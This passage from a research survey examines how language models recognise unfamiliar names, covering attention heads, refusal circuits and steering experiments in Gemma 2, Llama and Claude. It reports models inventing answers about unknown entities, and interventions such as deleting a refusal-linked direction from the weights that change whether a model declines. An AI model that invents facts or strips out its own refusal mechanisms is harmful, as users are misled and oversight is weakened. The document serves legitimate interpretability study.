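A further experiment by Chughtai and colleagues comes closer to that claim. They calculated what three heads that extract sports would output if each gave all its attention to the last token of a name. One of the three was L16H20, which the Google DeepMind team had studied in the same model. The outputs included basketball for Michael Jordan, soccer for David Beckham and tennis for Roger Federer. For Stephen Hawking, none of the three heads produced any word with a probability above 1%, whereas a head that extracts countries produced England and Britain. Full attention therefore recovers nothing when the name's vector doesn't contain the kind of fact a head extracts.

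However, Hawking is a famous person who isn't associated with a sport, so his case differs from that of an athlete the model has never encountered. The dataset contained only facts that ranked among the model's top ten outputs, so it can't show what the heads would extract from an unfamiliar athlete's name. Forced attention can also add irrelevant material. For the physicist Niels Bohr, one of the sport heads produced "energy" and "ATP", the name of both a molecule and the men's tennis tour.

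### Why attention might fall along with the content

The evidence so far explains why the answer is missing, but not why attention to the name is weak. One head in Pythia, L22H17, suggests a reason. It extracts basketball and no other sport. It attended strongly to Michael Jordan's name regardless of the prompt's question about him, but Chughtai and colleagues note that it attended less to the names of athletes in other sports. Those athletes may be just as famous, so the head seems to respond to what the vector contains rather than to whether the model recognises the name.

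A head can respond in this way because it computes the key and the value from the same vector. Suppose the vector at a name is *x*₀ + *mp*, where *p* is a direction that stands for "basketball player" and *m* is how much of it enrichment has added. In the same notation as for steering, the attention score and the transformed value are

score = (*q* · *x*₀*K*) / √*n* + *m* × (*q* · *pK*) / √*n*

value = *x*₀*VO* + *m* × *pVO*

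Less enrichment means a smaller *m*, which reduces the relevant content and, if *q* · *pK* is positive, the score as well. Suppose that at *m* = 1 the head has an attention weight of 0.6, that full attention would add 5 to the logit of "basketball", and that removing *p* would lower the score by 2. At *m* = 0, the weight drops to 0.17, but restoring it changes nothing because there is nothing to copy. At *m* = 0.5, the weight is 0.36 and full attention would add 2.5, so the head adds 0.89. Restoring the weight to 0.6 would raise this to 1.5. Weak attention is therefore harmless when the model has no knowledge of an entity, but when it has partial knowledge, weak attention further reduces the head's contribution, even without a separate recognition signal.

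Attention doesn't have to depend on content in this way, though. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer model can store and retrieve facts with two quite different mechanisms. In both, the entity's embedding is made up of one block per relation, and each block stores the answer as a list of +1s and −1s. With 4,096 entities, a block needs 72 numbers.

In one version, attention is uniform, meaning that the model attends equally to the entity and the question, and an MLP does the selecting. If *v* is a number in block *l* and the question asks for relation *j*, the MLP computes

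output = max(0, *v* − 2|*l* − *j*|) − max(0, −*v* − 2|*l* − *j*|)

For the requested block, *l* equals *j* and the output is *v*. For every other block, the subtracted amount is at least 2, which is larger than any entry, so both terms are zero. The other version has no MLP. Each relation has its own attention head, which copies a single block. The head attends to the entity when the question is about that head's relation, and to the question otherwise.

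Both versions give the same answers, so the presence of attention heads in a transformer doesn't establish that they do the selecting. When they do, their selection may depend on the question rather than on whether the entity is familiar. The construction also shows that attention can stay strong when facts are missing. Even with zeros in an entity's blocks, the matching head attends fully to the entity and copies the zeros, because the entity's key depends only on a marker that identifies the token as an entity. For attention to fall, a model must have learned keys that depend on the facts themselves or on something that accompanies them.

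Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models with uniform attention, and the MLP learned to select the attribute each question asked for. They then froze the MLP and changed only the entity embeddings to encode new facts, and the model could retrieve many of these without further training. In models with too few dimensions for all the facts, 78% to 84% of errors gave the right entity's answer to a different question. Attention was uniform throughout, so a model can fail to select a stored fact without any fault in its attention. These were one-layer models trained on random facts, and the researchers acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained language models is only correlational.

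### What restoring attention should do

If the carrier view is right, raising attention to an unknown entity to the level a known one receives should not recover correct attributes. At most, the heads would add something generic or irrelevant, as the sport head did with Niels Bohr. Recovering the correct answer would count against the view in those cases, but failing to recover it would be less informative because the model might never have stored the fact. An experimenter would also need to check whether the correct answer gains more than other plausible answers, because extra attention could make the model favour a different sport.

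The steering experiments are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the carrier view. Adding the unknown-entity direction lowered attention to names whose facts the model had stored. A defender of the view could reply that this direction normally accompanies a lack of content, and that the heads have learned to use it as a shortcut for finding names with little to extract. Steering would then lower attention by giving the heads a misleading cue. But even on this account, attention depends on a signal that can change while the facts remain, which is what defines a gate. The remaining disagreement is over whether the signal ever fails to match the stored facts without steering, for instance when the unknown-entity latent is active on a name the model can answer questions about.

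## The view that recognition decides whether to answer

A model that retrieves nothing about an athlete can still name a sport, because the question alone makes several sports likely answers. Missing information therefore can't fully explain why chat models often reply that they have no record of a person. Something must also raise the score of an opening such as "I apologize" above the scores of all the sports. On the third view, recognition mainly affects whether the model answers or declines, while the attention heads carry facts from the name in much the same way regardless.

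Models learn to decline questions mostly during fine-tuning, the later training stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce false answers.

### A refusal that is on by default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about people it doesn't recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball" and described the game. When asked in a user-assistant dialogue which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

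To trace the apology, the researchers trained an auxiliary network that splits the model's activity into features. Many of these features have a readable meaning, like the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers then drew a graph for this one prompt that shows how strongly each feature promoted or suppressed other features and the first word of the reply.

In the graph, features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group the researchers call "can't answer" features pushes more strongly against it. In other texts, these features are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond. On the Batkin prompt, part of their input comes from features that are active in almost any dialogue between a user and the assistant, so the model seems to lean towards declining before it takes the particular question into account.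 Features for unfamiliar names also push it towards declining. These too appear to be on by default, since the separate tokens of the name and a general feature for first names are enough to activate them.

When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Each "can't answer" feature was either inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. In this circuit, recognition works mainly by suppressing a refusal that would otherwise occur.

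To test the circuit, the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, and the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The Batkin result is good evidence that the features affect whether the model answers, because the model had no sport stored for him that the intervention could have released. The Jordan result shows that the model can fail to give a fact it has stored, but it leaves open whether "basketball" still reached the final position.

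Unexpectedly, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse. The researchers also had to use strengths well above the features' normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the first of these results could still fit. Let *k* be the activity of the known-entity features, and suppose that

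unfamiliar-name activity *u* = max(0, 2 − *k*)

"can't answer" activity = max(0, 3 + *u* − *k*)

For Batkin, *k* is 0, which gives *u* = 2 and a "can't answer" activity of 5. For Jordan, *k* is 6, and both *u* and the "can't answer" activity are 0. Forcing *u* to 2 on the Jordan prompt gives 3 + 2 − 6, which is below 0, so the model still answers. Reaching a "can't answer" activity of 5 would require *u* = 8, four times its value for Batkin. Inhibition from the known-entity features could therefore explain both the failed intervention and the need for high strengths. But under the same equations, setting *k* to 0 on the Jordan prompt would restore the full refusal. In the experiment, the model only sometimes gave an uncertain reply, so something else must favour answering in Jordan's case.

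The graphs take the model's attention weights as given, so they can't show whether recognition also changed how strongly the heads attended to either name.

The role a model is playing and the difficulty of the question can also influence these refusals. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) report that the same model, when told to act as a preschool student and asked about the square root of 27, said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, or when told to act as a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3. In the graph for the preschool prompt, features for role-playing as a child strengthened the "I don't know" response. A feature for hard problems also contributed, but it was active for the graduate student too, so it doesn't cause a refusal by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered as a preschooler, and activating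 it there made a refusal more likely.

This result comes from one prompt, Anthropic present it as an informal note, and it concerns arithmetic rather than a stored fact about an entity. Still, the instruction changed the reply without removing the model's ability to find the answer. The third view describes a refusal about an unfamiliar name in the same way.

### Steering and deleting the signal in Gemma 2

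Ferrando and colleagues tested refusals on more questions, using the same recognition latents they had used to change attention. They rewrote their unfinished sentences as questions and put them to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a reply as a knowledge refusal if it contained any of a set of stock phrases about lacking information or access to a database.

The main test used 100 questions about unknown entities. Without intervention, the model refused some questions about each of the four entity types. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The unknown-entity direction also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. For comparison,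 the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same layers and strengths. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker patterns.

The high steering strength is less of a concern for a further experiment, in which they deleted the unknown-entity direction from the weights. With *d* for the direction, scaled to length 1, each row *r* of every matrix that writes to the residual stream becomes

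new *r* = *r* − (*r* · *d*)*d*

In two dimensions, with *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and *r* = (2, 1), the overlap *r* · *d* is 2. Subtracting 2*d* from *r* leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no overlap with *d*. The edited model refused far fewer of the 100 questions. This shows that the chat model normally uses the direction when it declines, which adding a large vector could not establish. It also shows that refusals could have fallen further than they did with the known-entity latent.

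These results are hard to explain as side effects of retrieval. The model had failed every test question about these entities, so changing its attention to their names could hardly have affected its behaviour much through the facts it retrieved. The deletion results in particular therefore favour the view that this attention directly affects whether the model answers or declines.

The steering results show less clearly whether the effect depends on attention heads reading the direction from the name. Ferrando and colleagues added the directions at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The model chooses the first word of its reply at the last of these marker tokens, so the added direction could influence that choice there without any head reading it from the name. Steering the name alone, and then the marker tokens alone, would show how much of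 the effect depends on each.

In another test, Ferrando and colleagues asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it was sure it knew an entity. They steered only the last token of the name and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Steering with the unknown-entity direction lowered this difference for known entities, and steering with the known-entity direction raised it slightly for unknown ones. The difference was positive for unknown entities even without steering, so the model tended to answer that it knew them.

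This test bears more directly on the question than the refusal counts do, because the change at the name must have reached the final position by some route. The answer is also a judgement about the entity rather than a fact such as a birthplace. Recognition can therefore affect a model's reports about its own knowledge, but the test gives little reason to trust those reports.

### Why a base model has the signal

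The sparse autoencoders that supplied the latents were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, using ordinary text. The base model therefore had a direction for unfamiliar entities before fine-tuning taught it to decline questions about them. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, fine-tuning mainly had to teach the model how to respond to unfamiliar names, since the model could already distinguish them from familiar ones.

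The deletion experiment supports this inference, since removing the base model's direction from the chat model reduced refusals. It doesn't show what the direction did before fine-tuning. A model trained to continue text rarely needs to decline, but it could use a signal for whether to attend to a name or rely on the rest of the sentence to predict the next word. The direction's effect on attention would serve that purpose. If so, the direction came to influence refusals later, while still influencing attention.

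### Detecting an invented name without declining

A model can also distinguish invented names from real ones and still make up an answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Their main set had 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, holding out one question at a time for testing. From layer 5 onwards, the probe separated the two groups perfectly. A probe can do this by picking up differences in wording, but the researchers also found an attention head whose output almost perfectly separated obscure real entities from common ones.

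They then steered the model with the average vector for invented names minus the average for real ones. Refusals fell and the model made up more answers, although one might expect this direction to make it more cautious, since it also separated the groups perfectly.

A direction built from the output matrix worked better. The researchers averaged the rows for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for words that tend to open a confident answer, such as "The" and "Paris". On a larger set of 100 invented items, adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no false refusals on 50 real questions. This result is less surprising because the direction is built to raise the scores of cautious openings.

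Their results seem to conflict with the refusal experiments on the same model.

| Intervention in Gemma 2 2B, chat version | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the unknown-entity latent from layer 15 | Ferrando and colleagues | Almost every question refused |
| Deleting that latent's direction from the weights | Ferrando and colleagues | Far fewer refusals |
| Amplifying a latent for unrecognised names in layer 22, up to 50 times | Galeone and colleagues | No change in refusals |
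| Adding the average difference between invented and real names | Galeone and colleagues | Fewer refusals |
| Adding the direction for cautious opening words | Galeone and colleagues | Fewer made-up answers |

The layer-22 latent was a good detector of invented names, active on 88% of them and on none of the real ones. It may come too late to affect the reply, because the two main extraction heads, in layers 18 and 20, have already read from the name and only a few layers remain. Multiplying a latent's activity also does nothing at positions where it is inactive, whereas Ferrando and colleagues added their direction at the tokens before the reply whether or not the latent was active there. Many directions can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, and these results suggest that only some of them affect whether the model refuses.

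Galeone and colleagues measure how far detecting differs from declining by taking the cosine of the angle between two directions from the output matrix. The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. One direction, which they use as a detector, is for cautious openings, and the other contrasts refusal words such as "cannot" with compliant ones such as "Yes". The cosine was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions. Some of this small overlap is to be expected, because both directions promote "I" and suppress "The".

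The cosine was a poor guide to behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest value of the four models, only 0.20, yet in a small test it refused every question about an invented entity and answered those about real ones. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that detection and refusal are separate. They also acknowledge that some information about which names are real must reach Llama's output by a route that their directions don't capture.

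Fine-tuning hardly changed the angle in Gemma, with a cosine of 0.1197 in the base model and 0.1200 in the chat model. In the base model, real names lay further along the direction for cautious openings than invented ones did, and fine-tuning reversed that order. The base model already separated the two groups, and fine-tuning seems to have linked the invented names to cautious replies.

The researchers also tried to strengthen that link by rotating the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction:

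rotated direction = cos 15° × detection + sin 15° × (part of refusal at right angles to detection)

Steering with this mixture raised refusals from 40% to 73% on 30 new questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on 30 questions about plausible-sounding inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The rotation may have contributed little, however. In a preliminary test with 20 invented names, the unrotated direction raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and the rotation brought them to 90%, a difference of one question.

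In one of their experiments, they set the attention output of every layer from 17 to 25 to zero. The model then refused 75% of questions about invented entities, up from 60%, and still answered 95% of the real ones correctly. If they used the same set of 20 invented and 20 real names, the changes amount to three more refusals and one wrong answer, so the increase is uncertain. But refusals clearly did not depend on the heads in these layers, including the two extraction heads from the gating experiments, which fits the third view well.

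The high accuracy on real names is harder to reconcile with the gating view, in which these heads play an important role in recall. But the questions were easy, and in this model information starts to reach the final position at about layer 15, so some facts may have arrived before the layers where attention was removed. When the researchers removed attention from layer 13 onwards, the model answered none of the questions about real names correctly.

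Galeone and colleagues also tried to build an attention gate. They read the detection signal from the MLP output of a single layer and used it to scale attention in later layers. None of the nine versions changed the model's behaviour, and they attribute this to the signal being weak at any one layer. A gate learned by the model wouldn't have this limit, because an attention head computes its keys from the residual stream, which sums the contributions of earlier layers.

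### How answering and declining compete

If refusal is a separate process, it should be possible to identify which parts of the model favour it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, attempted this in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They compared the scores of possible first words at the end of the prompt:

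margin = highest logit of any other token − highest logit of an abstention token

The abstention tokens are 17 openings such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I". A margin below 0 predicts that the model will decline. This prediction matched the model's full reply 97.6% of the time.

In all ten models, the margin was lower on average for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. But it stayed at or above 0 for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models answered them. The researchers split the margin into contributions from each head and MLP. In replies that ended in a refusal, these contributions on average favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, when the total dropped sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that components favouring an answer tend to act early, and that those favouring a refusal act late and are often too weak to outweigh them.

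This order is compatible with the third view. In Gemma 2 2B, the main extraction heads are about 70% to 80% of the way through the model. If refusals develop similarly in this model, a fact could reach the final position before the components that promote refusal have much effect.

The researchers found the components with a method called causal gating, which multiplies each component's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. The researchers add these gates for the analysis, and the model itself does not operate them. Gating an attention head scales everything the head copies and leaves its attention weights unchanged. They trained the numbers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with a pressure to keep every component and then with a pressure to remove every component. They called components commitment-promoting if they stayed on despite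 the pressure to remove them, and abstention-promoting if they stayed off despite the pressure to keep them. Together, the two groups made up about 5% of the components in a typical model.

The labels can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because switching it off helps the model decline when it should. By the same rule, the method would label a component commitment-promoting if it added nothing on answerable questions and subtracted 1 on unanswerable ones, even though that component only pushes towards refusal.

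This may explain a result that the researchers call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components should have produced more refusals, but it mostly made models answer where they had declined. Models switched from declining to answering at a rate of 31.7%, compared with 3.4% for the reverse. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. If so, some of the components probably contribute to refusals.

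Amplifying the components gave results more in line with the labels. Moderate amplification of the abstention-promoting group reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased false refusals. Amplifying the commitment-promoting group had the opposite effect. Amplifying that group tenfold almost eliminated false refusals, whereas amplifying the abstention-promoting group even a thousandfold left many unsupported answers. This is fairly good evidence that refusal is the weaker side of the competition, but the two groups are less distinct than their names suggest.

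The study also doesn't isolate recognition. One of its three main datasets contains questions that nobody can answer, such as ones about future events. Another pairs questions with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and the third removes one of the documents needed to answer the question. A model should decline such questions even if it recognises every entity in them. Late components that favour refusal could respond to any of these problems, and the results don't show how much of their input comes from an unfamiliar name.

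### Whether this view competes with an attention gate

The two views conflict only if recognition has a single effect. Ferrando and colleagues changed attention in prompts that were unfinished sentences, where a refusal is not a natural continuation, so an effect on refusals can't explain their result. Nor can weaker attention easily explain the refusals. The simplest reading is that the same signal has both effects. At the name, it would change how strongly the extraction heads attend, and at the final position it would change the balance between answering and declining.

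It is harder to establish how much each effect matters for a fact the model does have, because a refusal hides what the model would otherwise have answered. In the earlier example of a basketball player, an experimenter could steer with the unknown-entity direction and force the reply to begin "He plays". The model should continue with "basketball" if steering only raises the logit of "I don't know", but with "football" if steering also lowers the head's attention to 0.17.

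The steering would have to stay in place while the model completes the sentence, because the attention heads can read from the name again at each new token. The experiment would also need players whose sport the model reliably knows. A name the model doesn't know, such as Michael Batkin, can't distinguish the two views, because both predict that the model will name a random sport once the refusal is gone.

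## Why attention to unfamiliar entities is weaker

A head's weak attention to an unfamiliar name could come from a recognition signal (the gating view) or from a lack of matching content (the carrier view). Unfamiliar names also tend to be rarer in the training text and have more unusual spellings, either of which could weaken attention without a recognition signal.

### How closely attention tracks accuracy and fame

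The broadest evidence of a correlation comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who tested the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts. Seven of the datasets ask for a single fact about an entity, such as a film's director. The other three ask for an answer that meets two conditions, such as a Nobel Prize winner born in a particular city.

The researchers measured attention by the attention weight *w* and by the norm, or length, of the entity's contribution *w* × (*xVO*). The norm depends on both attention and stored content, so a small norm can reflect either a low attention weight or little stored content.

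The researchers measured the popularity of 4,022 basketball players by counting the site links on each player's Wikidata page. On half the players, they trained a regression to predict popularity from the attention weights of every head in the model, then tested it on the other half. The Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted and actual popularity rankings, was at least 0.65 in all three models. However, the researchers left out players with fewer than 15 links because they found less meaningful signal there. This removed more than two thirds of the players in the dataset, including the most obscure, so the result mainly describes differences between moderately and very famous players.

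The charts that relate attention to accuracy use the norm, so either view can explain them. For questions about players' years of birth, accuracy rose with the total norm of the name's contributions across all layers. In comparisons between two model sizes, the name tended to contribute relatively more in the larger model on questions that only that model answered correctly.

To predict errors, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built SAT Probe, which goes back to the weights. With *A* for the list of attention weights on the entity, one for each head in each layer, and θ and *b* for learned numbers, the probe computes

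predicted chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ · *A* + *b*))

In the smallest model, *A* has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. If a name has several tokens, the probe uses the largest weight among them. The researchers also trained a version of the probe on the norms and compared both versions with the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the scores for Llama 2 13B.

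| Fact asked for | Confidence | SAT Probe, weights | SAT Probe, norms | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's year of birth | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Film's director | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Song's performer | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.75 | not available |
| Organisation's headquarters | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 | not available |
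| Person's mother tongue | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 | not available |

Across the three model sizes, confidence predicted better than the attention weights in 14 of the 21 single-fact comparisons, worse in six, and equally well in one. The attention weights did well for a method that ignores the model's output.

The probe predicted errors about equally well from the norms and from the attention weights, which is more relevant to the dispute. If the correlation came only from the amount of content the heads copied, the norms should have done much better. The attention weights therefore differ between questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. The carrier view could still be correct, since a head can attend less to a name because the name's vector holds less content.

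The probe also doesn't isolate the extraction heads. In the two smaller models, attention weights from the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as those from all layers on most datasets. Geva and colleagues found extraction mainly in the upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J. If the same is true of Llama 2, then much of the probe's signal comes from heads that don't extract the answer.

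### Fame, length and spelling

Popularity is the most obvious confound. Heads have had far more training on famous names, and this alone may make the keys of those names match the heads' queries better. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used site links to measure popularity. Attention weights predicted accuracy better than site links in all 12 comparisons where they had both, by 0.01 to 0.18, so attention reflects more than this measure of popularity. But they used site links only because they couldn't count how often each name occurs in the training data, and a direct count might predict accuracy better.

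The number of tokens in a name also complicates the comparison, since tokenizers usually split rare names into more pieces. Suppose a head gives two names the same total attention of 0.6. One has two tokens with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and the other has four tokens with weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Attention to the longer name looks much weaker if it is measured by the largest weight, as in SAT Probe. Adding up the weights can instead overstate attention to longer names. If every token of a name gets the same score, and the rest of the prompt counts for as much as two such tokens, a two-token name receives 2/4 = 50% of the attention and a four-token name receives 4/6 = 67%.

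Ferrando and colleagues compared known and unknown entities by measuring attention to only the last token of the name. This avoids both problems, but the result depends on how the name ends. When asked about Kelly Oubre Jr., Llama 2 attended mostly to "Oubre" and hardly at all to "Jr.". A comparison of last tokens could therefore show weak attention to a player the model knows well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose the largest attention weight because of such cases.

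Spelling is harder to measure. The least popular players in the dataset include Gur Shelef and Kimmo Muurinen, while the most popular include Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, so fame correlates with English-sounding names. A head that responds to the language of a name would therefore appear to respond to fame. The language of names may also help explain why SAT Probe does so well on mother tongues. A name like Danielle Darrieux suggests French, and if the model is more accurate for some languages than for others, a probe could predict errors from attention patterns that merely differ between French and Russian names.

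An experimenter could reduce these problems by pairing known and unknown entities with similar popularity, number of tokens and spelling. But the model would still have stored more about the known ones, so matching can't separate the effect of recognition from that of stored content. Steering avoids the confounds above because it keeps the name the same, but it only shows what an added signal can do. Explaining why attention is weak without intervention requires breaking the attention score on an ordinary prompt into its causes.

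### Why the attribution graphs left the question open

Anthropic's graphs from March 2025, which cover the questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, might seem suited to this, but they hold the attention weights fixed. For a feature at the name and a feature at the final position one layer later, the part of the link that runs through a single head is

link = activity of the first feature × activity of the second × how strongly *V* and *O* turn the first into the second × *w*

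If *w* is a constant, each feature's influence is proportional to its activity and the separate influences can be added up, which makes the graph readable. But the graph can't show influences on *w* itself. Suppose a feature for unfamiliar names halved a head's attention to Batkin. The link from his name to the answer would appear half as strong, but no line would connect the unfamiliar-name feature to the change. The graph would look much the same if the link were weak because the name had little content.

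The early graphs also summed the links through all heads, so they couldn't show which head carried the information. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed both gaps in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They acknowledge that the missing information had made the graphs useless for many prompts, because the main thing to explain was why a head attended where it did.

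### Splitting an attention score into features

Their method, called QK attributions after the query and the key, uses sparse autoencoders to split the vectors at both positions into features. The attention score then multiplies out into one term for every pair of features. Let *a* be the activity of a feature at the final position and *d* its direction, and let *c* and *f* be the same for a feature at the name. With *Q* and *K* for the head's query and key matrices, the pair adds

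*a* × *c* × (*dQ* · *fK*) / √*n*

to the score. The full score is the sum of these terms over all pairs, plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The researchers then sort the terms by size to see which pairs matter most.

An invented example shows how this could separate the two views. Suppose a feature for questions about sport has an activity of 2 at the final position. A well-known player's name has a "basketball player" feature with an activity of 3, and the head multiplies the two activities together and adds 0.5 times the product to the score. An unfamiliar name has an "unfamiliar name" feature with an activity of 4. On the gating view, the head also multiplies this activity by that of the sport feature, but with a weight of −0.25. On the carrier view, the head ignores the "unfamiliar name" feature, but the name's "basketball player" feature has an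 activity of only 1.

| Name | Sport question × basketball player | Sport question × unfamiliar name | Other terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known player | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar player, gating view | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 4 × (−0.25) = −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar player, carrier view | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The score falls by 2 in both cases, which would reduce a weight of 0.6 to 0.17. Measuring only attention would not distinguish the cases, but examining the terms would show whether something lowers the score or a positive term is missing. A real name could show both effects, and the sizes of the terms would then indicate how much each contributes.

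The attention weight on the name also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose the first token of the prompt, where attention often goes by default, receives all the attention that doesn't go to the name. Raising the first token's score by 2 would then reduce the weight on the name from 0.6 to 0.17, just as lowering the name's own score by 2 would. Recognition could work this way if the signal reached the final position and changed the query there. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every position, which provides the information needed to find such competition, but they acknowledge that they still have to look for it by hand.

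### Features that draw attention to a position

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. It answered B. The earlier graph for this prompt showed that information had come from the letter B, but not how the model had picked that option. In the new analysis, a fairly small group of heads attended to the tokens of option B because their keys contained "correct answer" features. Part of this attention came from a bias in the query, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The attention was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

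The researchers then changed the "correct answer" features only in the keys. They weakened these features on option B, and in some runs also strengthened them on A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

This resembles what the gating view requires. The feature that attracts attention indicates whether an option is correct, while the heads copy the option's letter. Recognition would similarly indicate whether a name is familiar, while the heads would copy a sport or a birthplace. However, three options in the quiz prompt compete for the heads' attention, whereas a question about a player often contains only one name, which competes mainly with the resting positions.

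Another experiment by Kamath and colleagues shows more clearly the effect of changing only the keys. The prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads responsible seem to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers chose the heads that contributed most to the completion, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at the token "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores.

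The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt, even though the values still contained everything the heads needed to copy the name. This shows that a feature in the keys can determine whether the model uses information available at a position.

When one head stops attending to a token, heads in later layers can start attending to it and make up for the loss. When the researchers held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. A recognition signal that closed only one or two extraction heads might therefore have little effect on the answer.

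In a different example, attention responds to stored content. To judge whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses one set of heads that attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two match, and another set that do so when they clash. Features for yellow and banana raise the attention score in the first set and lower it in the second, while features for red and banana do the opposite. When the researchers replaced yellow with red in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from one set to the other and the answer changed from yes to no. These heads depend on what the model has learned about bananas rather than on whether it recognises the word. On the carrier view, extraction heads work in a similar way.

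Language models can therefore contain both kinds of mechanism. None of these examples compares a familiar entity with an unfamiliar one, so they can't show which mechanism weakens attention to unfamiliar names. They also come from a handful of prompts in one model.

### Other ways to find what a head responds to

QK attributions require a trained autoencoder for every layer. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) instead look for the causes of attention in the head's own weights. They use singular value decomposition to split the matrix that combines queries and keys into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. They then search for the smallest set of earlier heads and MLPs, and the smallest set of directions, such that the head would not have attended to the token if those parts of the model had not written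 in those directions. To keep the search manageable, they replace the softmax with a simpler measure of how much the head prefers one token over the average of the others.

An extension called ACC++ drops this simplification. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each pairing of an earlier part of the model with a direction contributes to the actual attention weight. They remove the pairings one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, until the weight falls below a threshold. On a task where Gemma 2 2B must identify which of two people receives an object, this reduced the average number of components in the explanation from 688 to 87.

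They also applied ACC++ to a factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. According to their trace, the MLP in layer 17 adds a signal at the final position that directs a head toward geographic associations, and the head attends to "Dallas" and copies "Austin". This head, L18H5, is apparently one of the two main extraction heads that Ferrando and colleagues identified. In this case, its attention seems to depend at least partly on the kind of information the name provides, which fits the carrier view.

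This is only weak evidence against a gate, though. The trace covers a single prompt about a very familiar city, and a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. In a test on another task, only 31% of the signals in Gemma 2 2B had a description that reliably distinguished their typical contexts from random ones. To explain why a head attends to a token, ACC++ removes whatever supports that attention, so there may be nothing to remove when a head already attends weakly to an unfamiliar name. To detect a gate, the method would instead have to remove the signals that suppress attention until it rises.

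A third approach starts from a feature the researcher wants to find. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that have the feature with keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same. With *q* for a query and *k* for a key, they compute

difference = average of *qk*ᵀ with the feature − average of *qk*ᵀ without it

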